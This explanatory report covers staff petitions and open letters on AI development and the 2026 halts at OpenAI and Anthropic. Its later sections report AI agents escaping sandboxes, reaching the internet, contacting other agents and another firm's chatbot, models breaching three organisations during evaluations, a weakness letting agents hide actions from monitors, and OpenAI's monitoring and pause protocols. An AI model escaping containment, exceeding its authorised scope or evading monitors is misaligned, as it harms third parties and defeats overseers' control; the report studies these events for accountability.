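On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. About 500 people, or 65% of the company, signed at the outset, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* recorded the count passing 650 at 11:45 a.m. By the end of the day, 747 of 770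 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

These figures are unusually clear because reporters knew roughly how many people could have signed. Still, the percentage depends on the staff count used. One early report compared 505 signatures with a staff of 700, which gives 72%, while a staff of 770 gives 66%. The Associated Press also could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

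Several things made the threat to leave credible. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised a job to everyone at OpenAI, so the signers could expect to keep working with Altman and one another. Several executives had signed, so the board was unlikely to find managers to rebuild the company. Nearly all the staff had signed too, leaving too few people to replace those who left. Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, warned that without Altman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern".

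The directors seem to have understood this and resisted anyway. The signers alleged that when executives urged the board to resign, it replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. If that is accurate, at least some directors were prepared to lose the staff. This was not absurd for a board whose duty was to a mission and not to shareholders. But if most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued under directors with no such duty.

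Altman returned within days, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Besides the staff letter, the directors faced pressure from investors who were trying to bring him back, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not object to his return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. It is hard to say whether the staff or the investors would have succeeded alone.

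The 97% of employees who signed may not all have thought Altman should run the company. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a mass departure would have put that sale at risk. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign and that few wanted to work at Microsoft. Once most of a company has publicly signed a letter, the people who haven't are easy to identify. A secret ballot would probably still have produced a majority, but it might have been smaller.

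The letter concerned who should run OpenAI, and the signers did not ask the company to stop or slow any of its work. It is relevant here because employees with no formal power over the board overrode it on one of the most important decisions a board can make.

Employees could use the same power to resist a halt. If a board ordered a company to stop training its next model, and the chief executive and most of the staff thought the order was a mistake, a richer company could offer to hire them all. The board would then have to withdraw the order or let the work move elsewhere. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors had the authority to fire Sam Altman but could not keep him out of the job. A board that expected its staff to revolt might never order a halt.

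### Meta's employee data programme, 2026

In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screens. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, collected this data to teach AI models to carry out ordinary computer tasks. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told staff that models would learn more from Meta's own engineers than from the people other companies could hire to do tasks. When a manager asked how to opt out, Meta's chief technology officer replied that nobody could on a company laptop, according to Common Dreams (2026).

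In the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative*, employees demanded that Meta stop collecting their data for AI training. They complained that nobody could show them a completed privacy review when they asked. They also feared that the mouse-tracking software would capture passwords and immigration documents, and that they were training their own replacements. In May, organisers put up flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" in meeting rooms and on vending machines, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026).

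More than 1,000 of Meta's 78,000 employees, or about 1.3%, had signed the petition by May 20, the day the company began laying off about 8,000 people. The share was higher among employees affected by the software, which covered only staff in the United States. The layoffs may have encouraged some employees to sign because they had less to lose, and deterred others who worried that signing would get them laid off next.

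Meta made concessions in June, after the petition had passed 1,500 signatures. Employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes while doing something sensitive, and could ask for an exemption. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* presents these changes as a response to the petition and to complaints about laptop batteries and internet use. The petitioners rejected the changes and demanded that Meta scrap the programme "entirely, immediately, forever".

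Later that month, a Meta engineer discovered that employees across the company could open the collected data. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the exposed material filled 45,000 database tables and included private conversations and employee performance information. Meta suspended the programme while it investigated, and said it had no sign that anyone had improperly viewed the data. Critics inside the company pointed out that they had warned about privacy from the start.

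More than 1,800 employees had signed by then or signed soon after. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it restarted (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). Of the four disputes, only this one led to a pause, though the petitioners had asked for a ban.

The petition probably won the 30-minute breaks, but Meta gave the data exposure as its reason for the suspension. Without the petition, Meta might have fixed the access problem and quietly resumed. Doing so would have been harder after 1,800 employees had predicted the problem. Meta's promise to make participation optional answered one of their main complaints, but the company never accepted the broader objection to training AI on employees' work.

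### What gave the signatures force

| Petition | Share of staff | Cost of agreeing | Sanction | Result |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 5% | A contract worth a few million dollars | Bad publicity and about a dozen resignations | Google let the contract expire |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 97% | The directors' seats and their choice of chief executive | A joint threat to join Microsoft | Altman returned |
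| Google, 2026 | About 1% at most | A deal worth up to $200 million, and possible retaliation | Bad publicity and several later resignations | Google signed the contract |
| Meta, 2026 | About 2% | Training data from skilled employees | Bad publicity | Meta allowed short breaks, then suspended the programme after a data exposure |

The share of staff in support explains only part of this pattern. Very high support at OpenAI went with a complete victory, but Google gave way to about 5% of its staff in 2018, and Meta made concessions to about 2%. What Google stood to lose by agreeing fits its two cases better. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher described staff leverage as making controversial projects too costly to continue. By that reasoning, bad publicity outweighed a few million dollars in 2018 but not the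 Pentagon's money and displeasure in 2026. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since there are only four cases and they differ in so many ways.

The effect of replaceability is harder to judge. OpenAI's board faced losing its most sought-after researchers and almost everyone else at once, so its defeat doesn't show which loss it feared more. Meta's managers were cutting a tenth of the workforce, which suggests they considered many employees dispensable. Yet the programme depended on those employees' work for training data, which they couldn't easily withhold while the software ran on company laptops.

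Turner's idea that one indispensable person could stop a contract remains untested. He thinks Dean could have prevented the Pentagon deal by threatening to leave. Because the contract contains no binding concessions, he guesses that Dean made no such threat. But Dean may have objected strongly in private and lost. Dean left in August 2026 to found a start-up with three colleagues, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). He evidently had somewhere else to go, so a threat to leave would have been believable.

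Threatening to quit also suits some demands better than others. OpenAI's employees could have continued the same work at Microsoft, with the same colleagues. Researchers who want dangerous work to stop can't move to a rival so easily, because they would bring it the skills to do that work. If they leave the field instead, they lose their income and their influence over the project. Turner was unemployed when he published his account of leaving Google.

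## Open letters asking for slower AI development, 2018 to 2026

Outsiders who want a laboratory to stop its work usually have less leverage than its staff because they can't quit. They can still publish open letters, and AI researchers published several between 2018 and 2026. A 2018 letter about weapons worked within days because the signers could withhold something other than their employment.

### The KAIST boycott, 2018

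In February 2018, KAIST, a South Korean university, opened a centre for military AI research with Hanwha Systems, a defence company. Press reports said the centre would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. In early April, the same week Google's staff letter on Project Maven became public, more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced a boycott of KAIST. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, organised it, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed. The signers pledged not to visit KAIST, host its visitors or join any project with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control.

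The president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied almost immediately that KAIST had no intention of building such weapons. Within days, Walsh called off the boycott.

The fifty signers had leverage despite being a tiny share of the world's AI researchers. A university depends on visits, joint papers and its reputation abroad, and losing some of these signers would have hurt KAIST badly. They could easily work with other universities instead, so their threat was easy to carry out and believable.

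Shin also gave up little. If KAIST had never planned to build autonomous weapons, as he said, the boycott produced a public promise but changed no research. The centre stayed open, and the boycotters gained no right to inspect its work. They could renew the boycott if KAIST broke its promise, but they would first have to find out about the breach and agree on what "meaningful human control" means.

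### The six-month pause letter, 2023

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on March 14, 2023. Two weeks later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange this quickly.

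The signers said they did not want to pause AI development in general. During the six months, developers and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit them. The letter was less clear about what would happen if the protocols weren't ready in time.

It was also hard to tell which training runs the request covered. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power it used to train the model, so a rival could not compare its own plans with GPT-4. Developers can't know exactly how capable a model will be until they train it. A limit on computing power would have been easier to check, though it would not have accounted for improvements in training methods.

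More than 1,000 people signed at first, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The total eventually passed 30,000. Early on, almost anyone could add a name through an online form, and pranksters signed as Sam Altman and Xi Jinping. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was also listed but said he had not signed. The institute stopped displaying new names while it checked them.

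The Future of Life Institute says on its signatory pages that every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and a staff review. The institute marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the signer or found a public declaration by them. These checks can remove most impostors, but anyone in the world could sign, so 30,000 signatures don't show what share of AI researchers, or of any other group, wanted a pause.

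No leading developer announced a pause. In April, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an earlier version of the letter and did not describe this as complying with the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its next major model. Musk set up his own AI company, xAI, in the month the letter appeared and announced it in July.

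No company released a model clearly more capable than GPT-4 during those six months, but Google was training the kind of system the signers wanted to stop. No government imposed a moratorium. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the US government, and in November Britain held an international summit on AI safety. The letter may have helped make both politically easier, but neither stopped any training.

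Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study AI's existing harms. The letter cited a paper by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the dangers of large language models. The four objected that the letter's talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what AI could do and drew attention away from exploited workers, the use of people's data without consent, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose how they built their systems and answer for the results.

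Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. The letter did mention propaganda and the loss of jobs. Still, the critics were right that pausing the training of larger models would have done little about models already in use. A pause is therefore not enough to address the harms they study, though it might still reduce the risks from more capable systems.

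Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine he proposed an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to enforce it by bombing a data centre that broke the rules. If he is right about the danger, six months is far too short. The case for the weaker request is that more people could support it, and that a short pause would have tested whether rivals could stop together. No such pause took place, and the signers had no sanction comparable to the KAIST boycott.

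In May 2023, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The March letter had asked their companies to pause, but signing the May statement did not require them to change their plans.

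### The Statement on Superintelligence, 2025

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would remain until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The proposal is a moratorium, though it would amount to a ban if the conditions were never met.

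The 2023 letter set a minimum length for the pause but was vague about when work could restart. The 2025 statement set no length for its prohibition and put the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until both scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public supported building it.

The statement does not specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. Someone would have to decide which scientists count and how many could disagree before the consensus was no longer broad. A national academy of sciences, an international panel like the one that reviews climate research, and a committee of company scientists might well reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Whoever chose the judges would have much of the power to lift the prohibition. A drug company also has to prove that its product is safe,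 but it knows which regulator will review the evidence.

The scientists would also have an unusually hard question to answer, because the prohibition would prevent anyone from building a superintelligence to test. They would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, and some would reasonably doubt that the results applied to a superintelligence.

Public support is easier to measure, but it isn't obvious whose support should count. In the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. This suggests that the second condition was far from met in the United States, although the institute has a stake in the result. People in other countries would share the risk but weren't polled, and a referendum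 or parliamentary vote might give a different result.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy. Russell, who signed it, defended it as a demand for adequate safety measures, given that developers themselves say the technology could cause human extinction. Russell's argument supports setting some condition, but it doesn't answer Ball's objection, because a government that accepted the principle would still have to decide what counts as meeting the condition and appoint someone to judge it.

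More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign, and their companies kept working on more capable models.

### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

Nine months later, employees of those companies circulated a letter among themselves about the speed of AI development. Bloomberg first reported on the letter while it was circulating, and it became public on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI supported the effort, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that the signers came from nearly a dozen firms.

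*Pacing the Frontier* asked only that the US government support work with other countries on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development is the use of AI to do the research that produces better AI, so the request does not cover all AI.

The signers wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They did not say that it needed time now or propose who should decide when it did. A government could have granted the whole request by funding research into how to check what happens in data centres and opening talks with other countries, while every company continued training.

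Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to did not want a pause. But some signers wanted more than the text requested. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban, might soon become urgent. Another OpenAI employee signed but said they were "not in favor of stopping".

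People with such different views could sign the same statement because of its wording. It separates preparing to slow down from slowing down, and gives little detail about how bad the risks might be. thezvi thinks, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that a blunter text would have lost signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of superhuman AI, thought the drafters gave up too much to win this support. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either a model breaking into another company or machines replacing humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and worthwhile.

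According to The AI Daily Brief, the most common complaint was that the signers were asking the government to do something they could do themselves. This is unfair to most of them, since a training run continues when one engineer stops work. The complaint is fairer to Amodei, who runs a company. The signers answered that competition discourages any company from slowing down first. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work later in the year, so competition did not rule out short halts by a single company.

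### Who signed, and out of how many

A copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list from the evening of July 28 has 1,134 signers. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported the same number that night. The count had reached 1,293 when Financial Express published *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’*, and the programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 on August 2. It later rose to 1,386.

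About 82% of the eventual signers were therefore on the list by the end of the first day. The organisers seem to have gathered most of their support before publication, as the collector of private pledges does in the threshold model. Publicity then added 252 people but did not set off a rush among the thousands of colleagues who had not signed.

The July 28 copy lists 867 signers by name and 267 as anonymous. Anonymity probably made signing easier for people who feared their managers or colleagues, but outsiders have to trust the organisers about almost a quarter of the list. Colleagues can spot a false entry more easily among the named signers, because the anonymous entries show only an employer. An OpenAI employee who writes online as "roon" said he had signed under his real name and that the organisers had chosen to display his pseudonym.

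The named signers were unusually senior. Besides Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, they included Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta's AI laboratory; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". thezvi noted that xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

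Nearly half of the signers on July 28 worked at Anthropic. In a tally from that evening, which thezvi reproduced, Andrew Trask counted 546 signers from Anthropic, or 9.8% of its 5,567 employees on LinkedIn, and 350 from OpenAI, or 3.3% of 10,473. Because the employee totals come from LinkedIn rather than payroll records, these shares are best read as about 10% and 3%.

Trask's figure of 1.9% for Google is less reliable. He compared 199 signers with 10,219 employees, which thezvi treats as the number of staff at DeepMind, but some signers who listed Google as their employer work in other parts of the company, such as Google Cloud. The combined share of about 4% has the same flaw. Meta had 62 signers, but their share of its whole workforce would not be very informative, because most of its staff do not build frontier models.

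Even a reliable percentage needs careful interpretation, because Anthropic's employees were signing a statement that their chief executive had also signed. Doing so took less courage than opposing a contract he wanted.

Anthropic officially supported the petition. OpenAI said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely, and Meta declined to comment, according to Gold (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

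These endorsements make *Pacing the Frontier* very different from the staff petitions at Google and Meta, because employees and management at OpenAI and Anthropic were making the same request to someone else. The companies' support gave the request more weight in Washington, but it meant that the signers put little pressure on their own employers, and neither company promised to stop anything by endorsing it.

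### Did the letter create common knowledge?

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that AI companies might need ways to coordinate. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Two engineers at rival companies might each favour a coordinated slowdown but believe the other would never agree. Even if each learned the other's opinion privately, they might not know that the other had learned theirs. A public list with both names solves this problem because each engineer knows the other can see it too.

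The reactions of well-informed people support Schulman's claim. thezvi, who follows the industry closely, saw the letter as strong evidence of more support than he had expected. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, became more optimistic that companies and governments would choose a safer path, largely because of the letter, though he also cited evidence from the previous two months. If everyone had already known how many employees were worried, neither would have had much reason to change his mind.

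The leaders' views were less surprising. The Center for AI Safety had also wanted its 2023 statement to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and Anthropic had said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* mostly added information about the staff, including hundreds of people at competing companies who had signed together.

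The letter was less successful at conveying accurately what its signers had agreed on. Gold reported that they had urged the government to slow AI development, and the AI researcher David Krueger described them as begging it to do so. Both descriptions went further than the text and would have led readers to think that more than 1,000 employees wanted an immediate slowdown, when many of them did not.

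The letter made it widely known that many employees and several leaders wanted the option to slow down. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was glad that this view was "consensus across labs", but a list of supporters can't establish consensus because it doesn't record objections. According to The AI Daily Brief, people in the industry, including at Google DeepMind, accused the signers of virtue signalling.

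To coordinate a pause, each company also needs to know that its rivals would pause and keep their promise. The letter may have made talks easier to start, but none of the signers committed their company to stop if the others did, so it gave no company a reason to expect that a rival would stop.

### Washington's response

The US government was already restricting some models when the letter appeared. According to Nolan, it had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls, and had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures controlled who could use finished models but gave officials no way to slow the training of new ones or to check whether other countries were slowing theirs.

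Altman was in Washington that week, shortly before an August 1 deadline under an executive order on advanced AI that President Trump had signed in June. He told reporters that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development. He did not announce any commitment from them.

By September, Trump was leading the opposition to Amodei, Altman and Musk's calls for more government oversight. He called efforts to limit the technology a "conspiracy", according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian summary of an Associated Press report. Vice President JD Vance was cautious, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, largely deferred to the White House. Democrats pressed for a stronger response and held meetings on AI in both chambers. These politicians were reacting to the wider campaign rather than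 to the July letter specifically, but Trump's position made him unlikely to lead the effort the signers had requested. In November, Amodei was still calling for a law.

State lawmakers were more sympathetic. In a September 4 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They thought coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. They asked the companies to coordinate on their own, whereas the employees had asked a government to help. Their request did not remove the obstacle of antitrust law, which Geoff Penington of OpenAI had named as one of the barriers to a coordinated slowdown when he signed in July.

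## How OpenAI and Anthropic halted work in 2026

OpenAI had already begun stopping some of its research by the time employees published *Pacing the Frontier* in July. Between July and November, OpenAI and Anthropic halted several kinds of work and held back a finished model. Each halt covered only part of the company's work, and the company itself decided when to restart.

| Work halted | What continued | Dates | Who announced it | Stated reason | Condition for restarting |
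|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet-connected tools | Runs without these abilities | From July, lifted one workload at a time | OpenAI | Hugging Face break-in | New security controls |
| OpenAI: RL training of its latest models meant for release | Other research and customer products | Two weeks, announced August 18 | OpenAI | The break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
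| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Until August 28 | OpenAI | Same as above | More evidence that the model was aligned |
| Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Lower-risk training | Several weeks, announced August 31 | Anthropic | Improving security and alignment | Unclear |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Service to customers | September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | Tests, repairs and no internet access |
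| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | Reported September 28, still in force on November 18 | The press, then OpenAI | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | OpenAI's own safety standards |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next frontier model | Smaller-scale research and product releases | November to at least January 2027 | Dario Amodei | Security and alignment | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |

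### OpenAI's summer halts

Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the remaining workloads one by one, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

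Early evidence then suggested that Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. This gave OpenAI a second reason for caution, and it paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on August 18, apparently after it had ended.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned RL run was still on hold that day, while smaller runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. OpenAI wanted to use the smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment, meaning that a model behaves as its developers intend and accepts human oversight. It restarted the large run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Many other Astra workloads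 had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

OpenAI also gave its on-call staff a duty to pause work. Monitoring software now examines training and evaluation runs in which capable models use tools. If it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

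This puts the burden of proof on continuing, so the teams can pause without believing that a breach is more likely than not. The process is still slow compared with the speed of an AI agent. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something, so as much as an hour could pass before anyone stops the run. Even an hour's delay would have been a great improvement in July, when the attack on Hugging Face lasted from the 11th to the 13th.

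The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it watches, so OpenAI will keep paying for these safeguards long after the two-week pause.

### The September pause, step by step

On September 20, an AI agent that OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment exploited a configuration error to get onto the web and contacted another company's chatbot. A syndicated report on NDTV dates the incident to September 2, but this is probably a misprint. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed training on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, and the Press Trust of India had already reported the date as September 20.

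OpenAI stopped the affected training run. By September 25 it had announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this announcement to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites, so the September escape may not have been the only reason for the pause. Counting back 11 days from October 1 suggests that either the wider pause began on the day of the escape or OpenAI counted from when it stopped the first run.

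The order's scope is also ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies to training as well as inference, the order may never have covered pre-training, which doesn't need tools. OpenAI later said it had resumed RL training and internal inference, but didn't mention pre-training. The halt may therefore have been narrower than "OpenAI paused training" suggests.

During the pause, OpenAI set teams of its own AI agents to attack the research environment and look for ways out. The agents escaped from sandboxes (isolated software environments), moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate from them. After July, OpenAI had kept a few connections for routine purposes such as logging, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every service that used those connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes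 training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

Engineers patched the software, tightened network restrictions and improved the systems for monitoring and shutting down runs. OpenAI also warned the suppliers of the affected software, including the maintainers of a widely used data-compression tool. It said its tests had found no way for agents to reach the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, which is reassuring about easy escapes but gives little evidence about difficult ones.

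The tests also cast doubt on the August restart. OpenAI had resumed its largest RL run after a month of security work, and 23 days later a model in training got onto the internet. Either OpenAI's standard for restarting was too low or OpenAI was wrong to think it had met it. An outside reviewer with the power to delay the restart might have caught the problem.

METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in the year. On October 22 they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times. Their review did not act as a check on the decision to restart, because they had not verified OpenAI's fixes and they published their findings three weeks after training had resumed.

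OpenAI restarted work on October 1 with no live internet access for frontier training. It instead built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company will keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve.

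The public learned of the restart on October 23, from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then, training had been running for 22 days, twice as long as the pause. A rival that had paused its own training to match OpenAI's pause would have been alone in pausing all that time without knowing it. An unannounced restart does little harm if a company pauses only for internal repairs, but it would be a serious problem if several companies were pausing together.

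### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) gives Astra as an example of a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI gave no release date.

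### Anthropic's summer suspension and winter delay

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a computer network, in which a model practises tasks.

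Anthropic moved the start of pre-training from November to January to improve the alignment of its models and the security of their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief with the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. This delay was different because Anthropic was not responding to an accident. According to Lotz, Amodei stressed that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it.

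Pausing before pre-training is safer in one way than pausing afterwards, because nobody can steal a model that doesn't exist yet, and it can't escape. But nobody can test it either, so Anthropic has to rely on experience with weaker models to judge whether its precautions are sufficient.

Anthropic had disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on October 26, five weeks before Amodei's essay. It said the delay was meant to protect the weights from theft, and listed it among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic presented a known business risk as safety leadership once its shares were trading. The timing does look convenient, but the earlier disclosure is evidence that Anthropic had decided on the delay before Amodei wrote about it and expected it to hurt the business.

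The same critic notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9. These releases aren't good evidence that the delay did the company no harm, because a late start to pre-training affects products released months later. The 7% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay isn't good evidence either because, as the critic acknowledges, index funds had to buy the stock that day.

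Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

### Amodei's case for slowing without stopping

Amodei set out his reasoning in two essays, both called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the first, published on September 12, he proposed three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Democratic governments would work with industry to govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with some.

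In the second essay, Amodei asks for a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing of frontier AI development. He still opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are large, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

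Amodei bases his case for continuing on what he calls a "Race to the Top". He argues that if a leading company adopts a safety practice and recruits good researchers because of it, competitors will copy the practice. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies soon become more interested in it. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

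In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic influences its rivals but doubts that this outweighs the harm. He argues that Anthropic encourages them to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current practices are badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can influence others without being first. If so, Anthropic could delay a model by six weeks and keep much of its influence. The main disagreement is over whether careful engineering can make the risks small. Amodei mostly asserts that it can, and the accidents of 2026 are some evidence that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's engineering was careful enough yet.

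### Who decided

OpenAI published its August announcement in the company's name and did not say who ordered the pause. Amodei announced Anthropic's November delay as chief executive. No staff vote or formal consultation is documented for any of the halts. Companies rarely publish how they reach such decisions, so managers may well have consulted researchers in private. Employees had no public role in starting or ending a halt.

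A vote might not have favoured more caution. Lotz cites reporting by Madison Mills that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei rejected that view and disputed the reporting. Even if the reporting is accurate, it doesn't show a consensus within the company, but it suggests that staff at a safety-minded laboratory can disagree about how much control people should keep.

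OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release, so it could have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from reaching the public. But its veto, as publicly described, does not clearly cover training runs, and the September escape happened during one. OpenAI says a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. This wording does not require managers to bring every decision to either group.

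Without a clear veto, the committee could try to stop training by persuading the rest of the nonprofit's board to replace the directors of OpenAI's business. The threat would be powerful, but replacing directors would be a slow response to an agent that had just escaped. The on-call teams can act much faster, although OpenAI has not said whether senior managers can overrule them.

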